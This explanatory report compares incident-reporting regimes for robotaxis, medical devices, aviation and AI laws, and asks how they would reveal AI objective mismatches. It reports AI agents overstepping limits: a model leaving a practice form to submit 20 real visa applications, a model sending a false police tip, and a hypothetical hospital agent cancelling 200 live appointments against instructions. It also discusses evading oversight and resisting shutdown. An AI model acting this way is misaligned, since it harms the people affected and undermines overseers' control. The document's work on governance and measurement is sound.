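These data also show that a share and a rate can move in opposite directions. In two-vehicle crashes, other drivers hit Waymo cars from behind 40 percent less often per mile than they hit human drivers, though with only 13 such crashes the difference could be due to chance. These collisions still make up 20 percent of Waymo's crashes, compared with 11 percent of human drivers' crashes, because the gap between Waymo and human drivers is even larger for other crashes. Someone who saw only the shares might conclude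 that Waymo cars brake in ways that cause rear-end collisions.

### Objections to the human baseline

Teoh and colleagues compare Waymo with human drivers on average, including those who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. They also consider it legitimate to compare Waymo with sober, attentive drivers, which would be a harder standard to beat.

The cars may also have driven on easier roads. Waymo did not operate driverless cars on freeways during the study, so the researchers removed freeways from the human data. But 48 percent of Waymo's crashes occurred on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. No source gives the miles by speed limit, so nobody can correct for this. The results also varied by city, with Waymo's crash rate 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower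 in San Francisco, but 3 percent higher in Austin, where it had only two comparable crashes. Waymo drove proportionally more in some of these cities than human drivers did, but weighting the human rates by Waymo's miles in each city only changes the overall reduction from 68 percent to 67.

Robotaxis often drive with nobody inside, which also lowers their injury rate, because fewer people are at risk even if the driving is no better. Of the 64 Waymo crashes, 31 involved an empty car. The level of injury was unknown in seven crashes, but if all seven had caused injuries, Waymo's injury rate would still be about 72 percent below the human rate.

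Some critics object to where the data come from. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* answers a sceptical Bloomberg feature, in which the researcher Henry Liu called the numbers promising but said he had not seen an unbiased, transparent analysis. The IIHS study partly meets this objection, since its authors don't work for Waymo and judged each crash themselves, but they still had to rely on Waymo's narratives and mileage. In an April 2026 letter, IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to ban the redaction of entire narratives and to require all companies to report monthly mileage by location.

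The evidence that Waymo's cars crashed less often than the average human driver in these areas is strong because several methods with different weaknesses produced the same result. It doesn't apply to other companies or explain why the remaining crashes happened.

The Waymo crash data can be used to set a rough ceiling on how often a wrong objective causes a crash. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor to 10 of the 64 crashes. If a wrong objective had caused all ten, the rate would be 0.2 crashes per million miles, with an upper limit of about 0.4 at 95 percent confidence. Few other deployed AI systems have public data detailed enough for even this calculation. The ceiling leaves out mismatches that cause no crash, such as a car that blocks an ambulance because it gives too much weight to stopping safely. It could also miss crashes in which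 the car's excessive caution led someone else to hit it, if the researchers blamed the other driver.

### Reports on medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused or contributed to. Manufacturers must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again. They usually have 30 days to report after learning of the event. Hospitals have narrower duties, while doctors and patients can report voluntarily. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience).

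The FDA warns that reports alone cannot establish how often events occur, whether their rate has changed, or which of two devices is safer. Some events go unreported, and the database does not record how often people use each device.

In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) searched MAUDE for reports on 823 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had cleared between 2010 and 2023. They found 943 reports, and fewer than five devices accounted for over 98 percent of them, leaving at most 18 reports for the more than 800 others.

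Such a low number could mean that most of these devices are safe, but it could also mean that few hospitals use them or that staff don't recognise their failures. A radiologist who misses a tumour after software marks a scan as normal may never learn that the software was wrong.

The rules also make a wrong objective easy to overlook. They define a malfunction as a failure to meet the device's specifications or otherwise perform as intended, and the intended use is the one on the label. If a device's specifications called for it to rank patients by predicted spending, as the health-cost software did, its manufacturer could conclude that it had not malfunctioned. The manufacturer would still have to report a resulting death, but only if someone connected the death to the ranking. The form has codes for the problem and space for a narrative, but no question about what the software was trained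 to predict.

Narratives can still reveal other causes. In *More than algorithms*, Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023) read 266 MAUDE reports on devices that use machine learning. Problems with input data contributed to 82 percent of the events. Only 7 percent involved a problem with how people used the device, but these events were about four times as likely to cause harm. A user or manufacturer can notice bad input in a single case, whereas a badly chosen training target usually shows only across many patients. Its absence from such reports is therefore weak evidence that it is rare.

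Even companies that report do not always meet the deadline. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined over 4.4 million manufacturer reports on devices of all kinds. About 71 percent arrived within 30 days, 14 percent were late, and the rest lacked a usable date. Two-thirds of the late reports took more than six months. The study could not count events that manufacturers never reported.

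### Aviation's investigators and its confidential reports

Aviation collects reports of accidents and lesser mistakes through separate institutions. In the United States, aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of accidents and certain serious incidents. The NTSB investigates to establish why an accident happened so that others can prevent similar ones. It is independent of the aviation regulator and cannot fine anyone. Its investigators can obtain flight recordings, maintenance records and design documents, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

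The NTSB also uses this access to investigate selected road crashes, including one in 2018 in which an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path. Its design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also programmed the car to delay emergency action for one second, to avoid braking hard for false alarms.

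A coder could use these details to separate a lack of capability (the faulty classification) from a possible misspecification (the weight given to avoiding false alarms). The official probable cause, however, was that the safety operator had been looking at her phone, so someone who copied only that line into a database would record human error. Even when a full investigation supplies the evidence, the cause label depends on the question the coder asks.

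Pilots and controllers also make many mistakes that don't cause an accident and that nobody else may notice. Since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary reports of such mistakes and removes the names. NASA cannot punish pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can, first tried to run a similar programme itself but handed the job to NASA because people were reluctant to report their own mistakes to their regulator.

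A person who reports within ten days can also avoid a fine or a licence suspension if the FAA later finds a violation. The protection doesn't apply to deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. This protection encourages reporting, but it also affects what people report. A pilot who thinks the radar has recorded a deviation from the assigned altitude has more to gain from reporting than one whose mistake left no trace. NASA therefore warns against using the number of reports on a topic to infer how common the problem is.

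Protecting people who reported errors increased reporting in Danish air traffic control. Controllers had reason to fear punishment and publicity if they reported their own errors. A 2001 law made reporting compulsory, kept the reports confidential and protected most reporters from penalties. *The creation of an aviation safety reporting culture in Danish air traffic control* (Nørbjerg, 2003) reports that filings rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year.

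Danish airspace can't have become 60 times more dangerous in a year, so nearly all of this increase must come from changes in reporting. If the number of events was roughly constant, the old system had captured less than 2 percent of what controllers were willing to report under the new one. The comparison can't isolate the effect of protecting controllers from penalties, because the law also made reporting mandatory and confidential. Many of the new reports were probably about milder events. Even so, a change in reporting could clearly produce a rise as large as the fivefold one the Loss of Control Observatory found on X.

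### Which institution supplied which quantity

| Regime | Counts | Causes | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated-driving crashes (NHTSA) | Compulsory reports from named companies | Narratives, which companies can ask to withhold | Miles that Waymo chose to publish |
| Medical devices (FDA) | Compulsory reports from manufacturers and hospitals | Problem codes and the manufacturer's own account | None |
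| Aviation accidents (NTSB) | Nearly complete | Independent investigation | Flight hours, from airline filings and FAA surveys of other operators |
| Confidential aviation reports (NASA) | Voluntary and unrepresentative | The reporter's own account | None |

In each of these regimes, mandatory reporting produced accident counts but not exposure data, such as miles driven or hours flown. Airlines file their flight hours under separate rules, and Waymo published its mileage voluntarily. This is why *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* treats incident reporting as surveillance and reserves stronger comparative claims for studies that adjust for exposure. Even those claims depend on matching roads, places and operating conditions.

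Good evidence about causes required investigators with access to internal records, and such investigations are expensive. They work in aviation partly because accidents are rare enough for the NTSB to investigate nearly all of them, so its findings can also show what share of accidents each cause accounts for. The NTSB investigates only a few road crashes, chosen because they raise important safety questions, and their causes may not be typical. Teoh and colleagues already consider it unsustainable to read every crash narrative as robotaxi fleets grow. For AI systems with millions of users, investigators would have to examine a random sample of reported failures to estimate what share involve a wrong objective.

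## What the new AI reporting laws would add

Reporting duties for AI are much newer than those for aircraft or medical devices. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require some AI companies to report certain failures, and in late 2026 several other governments were considering similar rules.

### The laws already passed

The EU AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, which include those used for hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Article 55 covers general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", mainly the most capable language models. Companies can sign a code of practice that sets out what an Article 55 report should contain. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover frontier models, which developers train with very large amounts of computing power.

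| | EU Article 73 | EU Article 55 and code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers of systemic-risk models | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| What they report | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches under the code | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with model weights; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | Similar events to California |
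| To whom | National authorities | EU AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Cause analysis | The provider must investigate | Chain of events and root-cause analysis under the code | A short description of the incident | A short description of the incident |
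| Publication of individual reports | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Start | With the high-risk rules | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Articles 73 and 55 of the EU law both use the legal term *serious incident*. Mengesha and colleagues argue that its definition leaves out many harms most people would consider serious. Reports under the two articles go to different authorities, which have no mandate to combine or publish them. California will at least produce an annual summary with the companies' names removed.

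Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, expected the European Commission's guidelines on Article 73 to take effect in August 2026. In July, however, the EU adopted a package of amendments, known as the Omnibus, that set new dates for high-risk duties: 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, and 2 December 2027 for other high-risk systems (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably produce few reports before those dates. Fernández Ashman and colleagues criticized a draft of the guidelines, and a final version could differ.

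### Demands and proposals in late 2026

A series of incidents prompted US federal action in October. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one in which Anthropic asked a model to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August, but the department processed none of them.

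The White House's Super Intelligence Force then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It had no procedure for these disclosures yet, and a few days later it put Emil Michael, a defence official, in charge of designing one. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents.

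These practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. An event can count even if it affects nobody outside the company. Events caused primarily by an attacker's hidden instructions don't count, which helps separate security breaches from objective mismatches. The practices also cover near misses.

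The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in Congress on 25 June, would make reports compulsory (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). According to the sponsor's announcement (Gladewater Mirror, *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*), the Department of Commerce would choose which models to cover, and their developers would have to report dangerous activity within seven days of discovering it. Reportable events would include attempts by a model to evade human oversight or resist shutdown. Commerce would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases within 48 hours.

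News reports seem to disagree about whether Australia will require companies to report immediately when their models go rogue. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that the country "will make it mandatory". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reported that officials would only consider such a rule.

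The Australian government made two announcements on 10 November, both covered in Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). It accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare portal breach, including one to *consider* mandatory, time-bound reporting of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. It also announced that it would legislate safety standards for frontier AI companies, including rapid notification of incidents. Neither announcement created a duty to report. The law firm Piper Alderman notes in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) that the government published no draft law, start date or definition of an incident.

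A parliamentary committee's final report has since recommended clear reporting deadlines, but Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) stresses that the recommendations don't change current law. OpenAI has said it would support mandatory reporting in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

The United Kingdom is at an earlier stage. In November, a House of Commons committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which calls for new AI safety legislation. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* lists the ten weaknesses the committee found in British safeguards, including the lack of mandatory reporting for incidents and near misses.

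### Two mismatches tested against the laws

These rules would reveal some kinds of objective mismatch but not others. Two hypothetical hospitals in a place where all the rules apply illustrate the difference.

At one hospital, software ranks patients for extra care by predicted spending instead of medical need, as in the health-cost case.

The other hospital uses an agent built on a frontier model. Staff tell it to test a scheduling program on a copy of the hospital's records and to leave the live system alone. The copy fails to load, so the agent switches to the live system and cancels 200 appointments. In one version, staff restore the appointments within an hour. In another, a patient misses urgent treatment and dies.

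| Law or proposal | Ranking by spending | Agent disobeys, nobody hurt | Agent disobeys, patient dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 73 | Possibly, as discrimination | Probably not | Only if the agent is part of a high-risk system |
| EU Article 55 and code | No | Probably not | Probably, if the model poses a systemic risk |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No | Only if the agent deceived its developer and catastrophic risk increased | Probably, as loss of control |
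| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | No | Possibly, as evading oversight | Possibly, as evading oversight |
| US agencies' practices (voluntary) | No | Only in training or evaluation | Only in training or evaluation |
| Australian standards (planned) | No | Depends on the definition of an incident | Probably |

Only Article 73 could realistically cover the ranking software. The software would have to count as high-risk, which is plausible if a public authority uses it to decide who receives health services. The provider would also have to know about the problem and connect it to a listed harm. It would be hard to show that missing out on extra appointments seriously harmed a patient's health, but easier to show discrimination against an ethnic group once someone had compared the groups. If the software overlooked sick patients of every group equally, it might never produce a reportable incident.

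Most of the laws would also not require a report about the agent that cancelled appointments without hurting anyone. The agent behaved the same way in the harmful version, where a patient happened to need urgent treatment. The case of Anthropic's visa applications resembles the harmless version. Neither SB 53 nor Article 55 clearly required a report, and Anthropic told the government about the applications itself.

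Filings under these laws would therefore contain the most severe mismatches by agents and very few badly chosen proxies. The share of mismatches calculated from these filings would mostly reflect how often frontier agents do serious damage.

### What investigators need to establish a cause

A report to an authority may still leave the cause of an incident unknown. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* sets out what investigators would need to identify it. The paper groups causes into system factors (such as training and the developer's standing instructions), contextual factors (such as the wording of the task and the tools available) and "cognitive errors" (flaws in how the agent observes, interprets, decides or acts). The last term describes behaviour and doesn't imply that an agent thinks like a person.

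The list of system factors covers both forms of objective mismatch. Human feedback can specify an undesirable proxy goal, such as maximising approval (misspecification), and training can fail to teach the intended goal robustly (close to goal misgeneralization).

The table compares the information that investigators would need with what the rules require in a report.

| Information | What it helps to establish | EU code of practice | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
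|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions from the user and developer | Whether the instructions expressed what people wanted | Relevant inputs, within the root-cause analysis | Not required |
| The agent's outputs, actions and reasoning traces | What the agent did and what it appeared to pursue | Outputs, but no specific duty to include reasoning | Not required |
| Exact model and system version | Whether other incidents share the cause | The model involved | Not required |
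| Training data, feedback and records of changes | Whether the reward was wrong or the model learned a different goal | Only as far as the root-cause analysis covers them | Not required |
| Tools and permissions | Whether the agent had access it didn't need | Only as far as the root-cause analysis covers them | Not required |
| Access to the model and its software | Whether investigators can reproduce the failure | Not part of the report | Not required |

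Logs often contain personal information, and details of training are commercially sensitive, so *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends including only some of this in the first report: the exact version, basic facts about the tools and a redacted log. The company would keep complete records for investigators who ask for them.

In the case of the visa applications, these records could help investigators work out what went wrong. If the instructions never mentioned that the model had to stay on the practice site, they misspecified the objective. If they did mention it, the model's reasoning might show whether it mistook the real site for another practice copy, which would be a capability failure, or recognised the real site and continued anyway. If it continued knowingly, investigators would need the training records to find out whether the model had earned rewards for completing forms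 even when it broke a rule, or whether the rewards were sound and it had still learned to complete forms regardless of the rules.

Even complete records may not show whether a system pursued the wrong objective, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect the process that produced its action. According to the framework, regulators may also lack the expertise to analyse such incidents in depth.

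Records can also disappear. In 2025, according to the same paper, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a policy violation. Some approved business customers could arrange for no storage at all. If a customer discovered a mismatch after two months, the conversation might already have been deleted. For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act requires companies to keep automatic logs for at least six months. Six months of logs would cover many failures by agents, but the fault in the health-cost software went undetected for years.

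Beyond the incident report, EU authorities can obtain a high-risk system's technical documentation and training data. The provider must tell them before altering the system in a way that could affect the analysis of the cause. The US agencies' voluntary practices also include analysing root causes, keeping tamper-resistant logs and reconstructing the agent's actions.

Explaining a failure in ranking software takes much less information. Knowing what quantity the software was trained to predict might be enough. A form with separate fields for the operator's goal and the training target would have listed "medical need" next to "next year's spending." None of the laws in the first table requires those two fields.

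### Why recorded incidents may rise

Reporting laws make a failure more likely to be recorded, so the number of recorded incidents should rise even if AI systems fail no more often. If 1,000 failures a year meet a law's definition and the share recorded rises from 2 to 60 percent, the count grows from 20 to 600. Even if failures fell by half over the same period, the count would still rise from 20 to 300.

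Several other effects could add to the increase. A company that operates worldwide might report the same incident to the EU, California and New York. Under the EU code, a single incident can produce an initial report, updates at least every four weeks and a final report. Companies worried about penalties may report doubtful cases, and those that search old logs to prepare for a law may find failures from previous years.

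The new laws could lead to more reports to authorities but fewer disclosures to public databases such as the AI Incident Database, because a company that has told a regulator about an incident in confidence may feel less pressure to publish it.

Researchers could partly separate better reporting from a real rise in incidents by grouping incidents by the date they happened, merging duplicates and comparing trends by severity. If recorded deaths stay at about 10 a year while minor incidents rise from 10 to 300, better reporting is the more likely explanation, because deaths were harder to overlook before the law. This check is weaker when nobody connects a death to an AI system.

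Researchers could use two independent lists of incidents to estimate how many both had missed. Suppose a regulator has 60 incidents, a public database has 40 of the same kind, and 20 appear in both. The regulator's list contains half of the database's incidents. If it also contains half of all incidents, the total is 120, and 40 of them are on neither list.

This method, which ecologists use to estimate animal populations, assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to appear on the other. That assumption is doubtful here, because a news story can prompt a company to file a report. The overlap would then be too large and the estimated total too low. Making the estimate also requires access to both lists, and the regulator's is usually confidential.

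### Shorter delays but no count of uses

The laws mainly shorten the time between a company discovering an incident and reporting it to an authority. They do much less to shorten the time before discovery, because the deadlines start when the company becomes aware of the incident or determines that one has happened.

Hoefer describes a case in which an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about the incident in early October. Most of the delay came before any reporting deadline would have started. Even if Anthropic had told the police on the day it found the tip, the delay would still have been about two months.

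The public may not learn of incidents any sooner, because none of the four regimes requires publication of individual reports. Annual summaries would help with totals, but to correct for delays, researchers need to know when each incident happened, was discovered and was reported. A summary that gives only the number of reports received in a year would mix old incidents with new ones.

The laws would add least to what is known about exposure, meaning how much a system is used. None of the four regimes requires an incident report to state how many sessions, decisions or users the system had. The EU plans a public register of high-risk systems, which could eventually be used to count products, but not to measure how heavily people use them.

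| Missing quantity | Likely effect of the laws |
|---|---|
| Counts | Large improvement for severe incidents at frontier companies, little for ordinary failures |
| Causes | Some improvement under the EU code, little under the state laws |
| Detection lag | Little direct effect |
| Disclosure lag | Shorter for authorities, possibly unchanged for the public |
| Exposure | Almost none |

### Objections and replies

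Critics of the high thresholds want companies to report less serious events. Hoefer argues for including near misses because they can show what nearly fails repeatedly, while an accident shows what failed once. Including them would also make the record depend less on luck, as with the two versions of the hospital agent. But lower thresholds could produce more reports than most authorities could investigate. If a company has ten million sessions a month and one in 10,000 contains a minor mismatch, it would have to file 1,000 reports a month. A regulator could instead require individual reports of severe incidents and a random sample of the rest, which would also give better estimates of the share of incidents with each cause.

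Whether reports should be confidential is harder to judge. If they are, outsiders can't check the causes they list. But Hoefer points out that a candid report, which explains what engineers knew and which safeguards fell short, could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as someone trying to prevent the next incident. So a company that expects its report to be published may describe the cause as vaguely as the law allows.

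Australia's parliamentary committee proposes barring regulators from imposing penalties based on what companies must report about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators could still investigate independently and penalise what they found. This resembles the protections that encourage pilots to report mistakes. The government has agreed to explore similar protections, although its November announcement did not mention them. Separately, the public could be given cause labels and dates without company names, but there are so few frontier developers that readers might easily guess which company was involved.

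Fernández Ashman and colleagues object that the EU's draft guidelines assume one system causes one incident at one time. They cite pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that reacted to each other and pushed prices up without any agreement between sellers. An authority looking for a single faulty system in such a case might find none.

This gap matters a lot for counting harm, but perhaps less for counting objective mismatches. If each fuel seller wanted higher profits and its algorithm delivered them, every algorithm did what its operator wanted, even though drivers paid more. The assumption causes more trouble when one company's agent passes a distorted goal to another's. Both companies might then report the incident, or each might leave it to the other.

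Fernández Ashman and colleagues also criticise the draft for giving users, researchers and whistleblowers no structured way to report. That could be a serious weakness in detecting misspecified proxies, since outside researchers discovered the health-cost problem. The EU AI Act lets anyone complain to a national authority about a breach of its rules, and California must accept reports from the public, but neither gives outsiders the data they would need to notice that a system has the wrong target.

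Companies and some lawmakers worry more about the burden of complying with many different laws. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes a draft bill that would require large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the federal government. The bill would also block states from regulating frontier model development, and Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reports that the block would last three years. Critics say this would prevent states from passing stronger safety rules. A single national form would reduce duplicate reports and make incidents easier for researchers to compare. But researchers could not treat the new counts as a continuation of the old ones if the state duties ended before the federal one began, or if the definitions changed.

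Perhaps the most serious objection to reporting laws is that they can discourage companies from looking for failures, since a company can't report a failure it hasn't found. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes planned penalties for companies that fail to notify the government quickly. Such penalties deter companies from hiding incidents they know about, but could also give them a reason not to look for others.

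The EU partly addresses this by requiring companies to monitor high-risk systems after deployment, and its code contains similar commitments for systemic-risk models. But Mengesha and colleagues note that neither the requirement nor the code specifies how companies should analyse the data. The Australian committee would go further and place independent evaluators inside frontier companies, with access similar to employees'.

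A simpler addition would be to make companies report how many sessions they reviewed. Suppose company A reviews a million randomly chosen sessions and finds 100 mismatches, while company B reviews 10,000 and finds five. B's measured rate is five times higher than A's, even though A found 20 times as many mismatches, although five cases are too few for a precise estimate. Anthropic published the number of runs it had reviewed when it disclosed its unauthorised-access incidents in July 2026. If reporting laws required the same figure for ordinary use, along with how the company chose and checked the sessions, the reports would contain both counts needed to calculate a rate.
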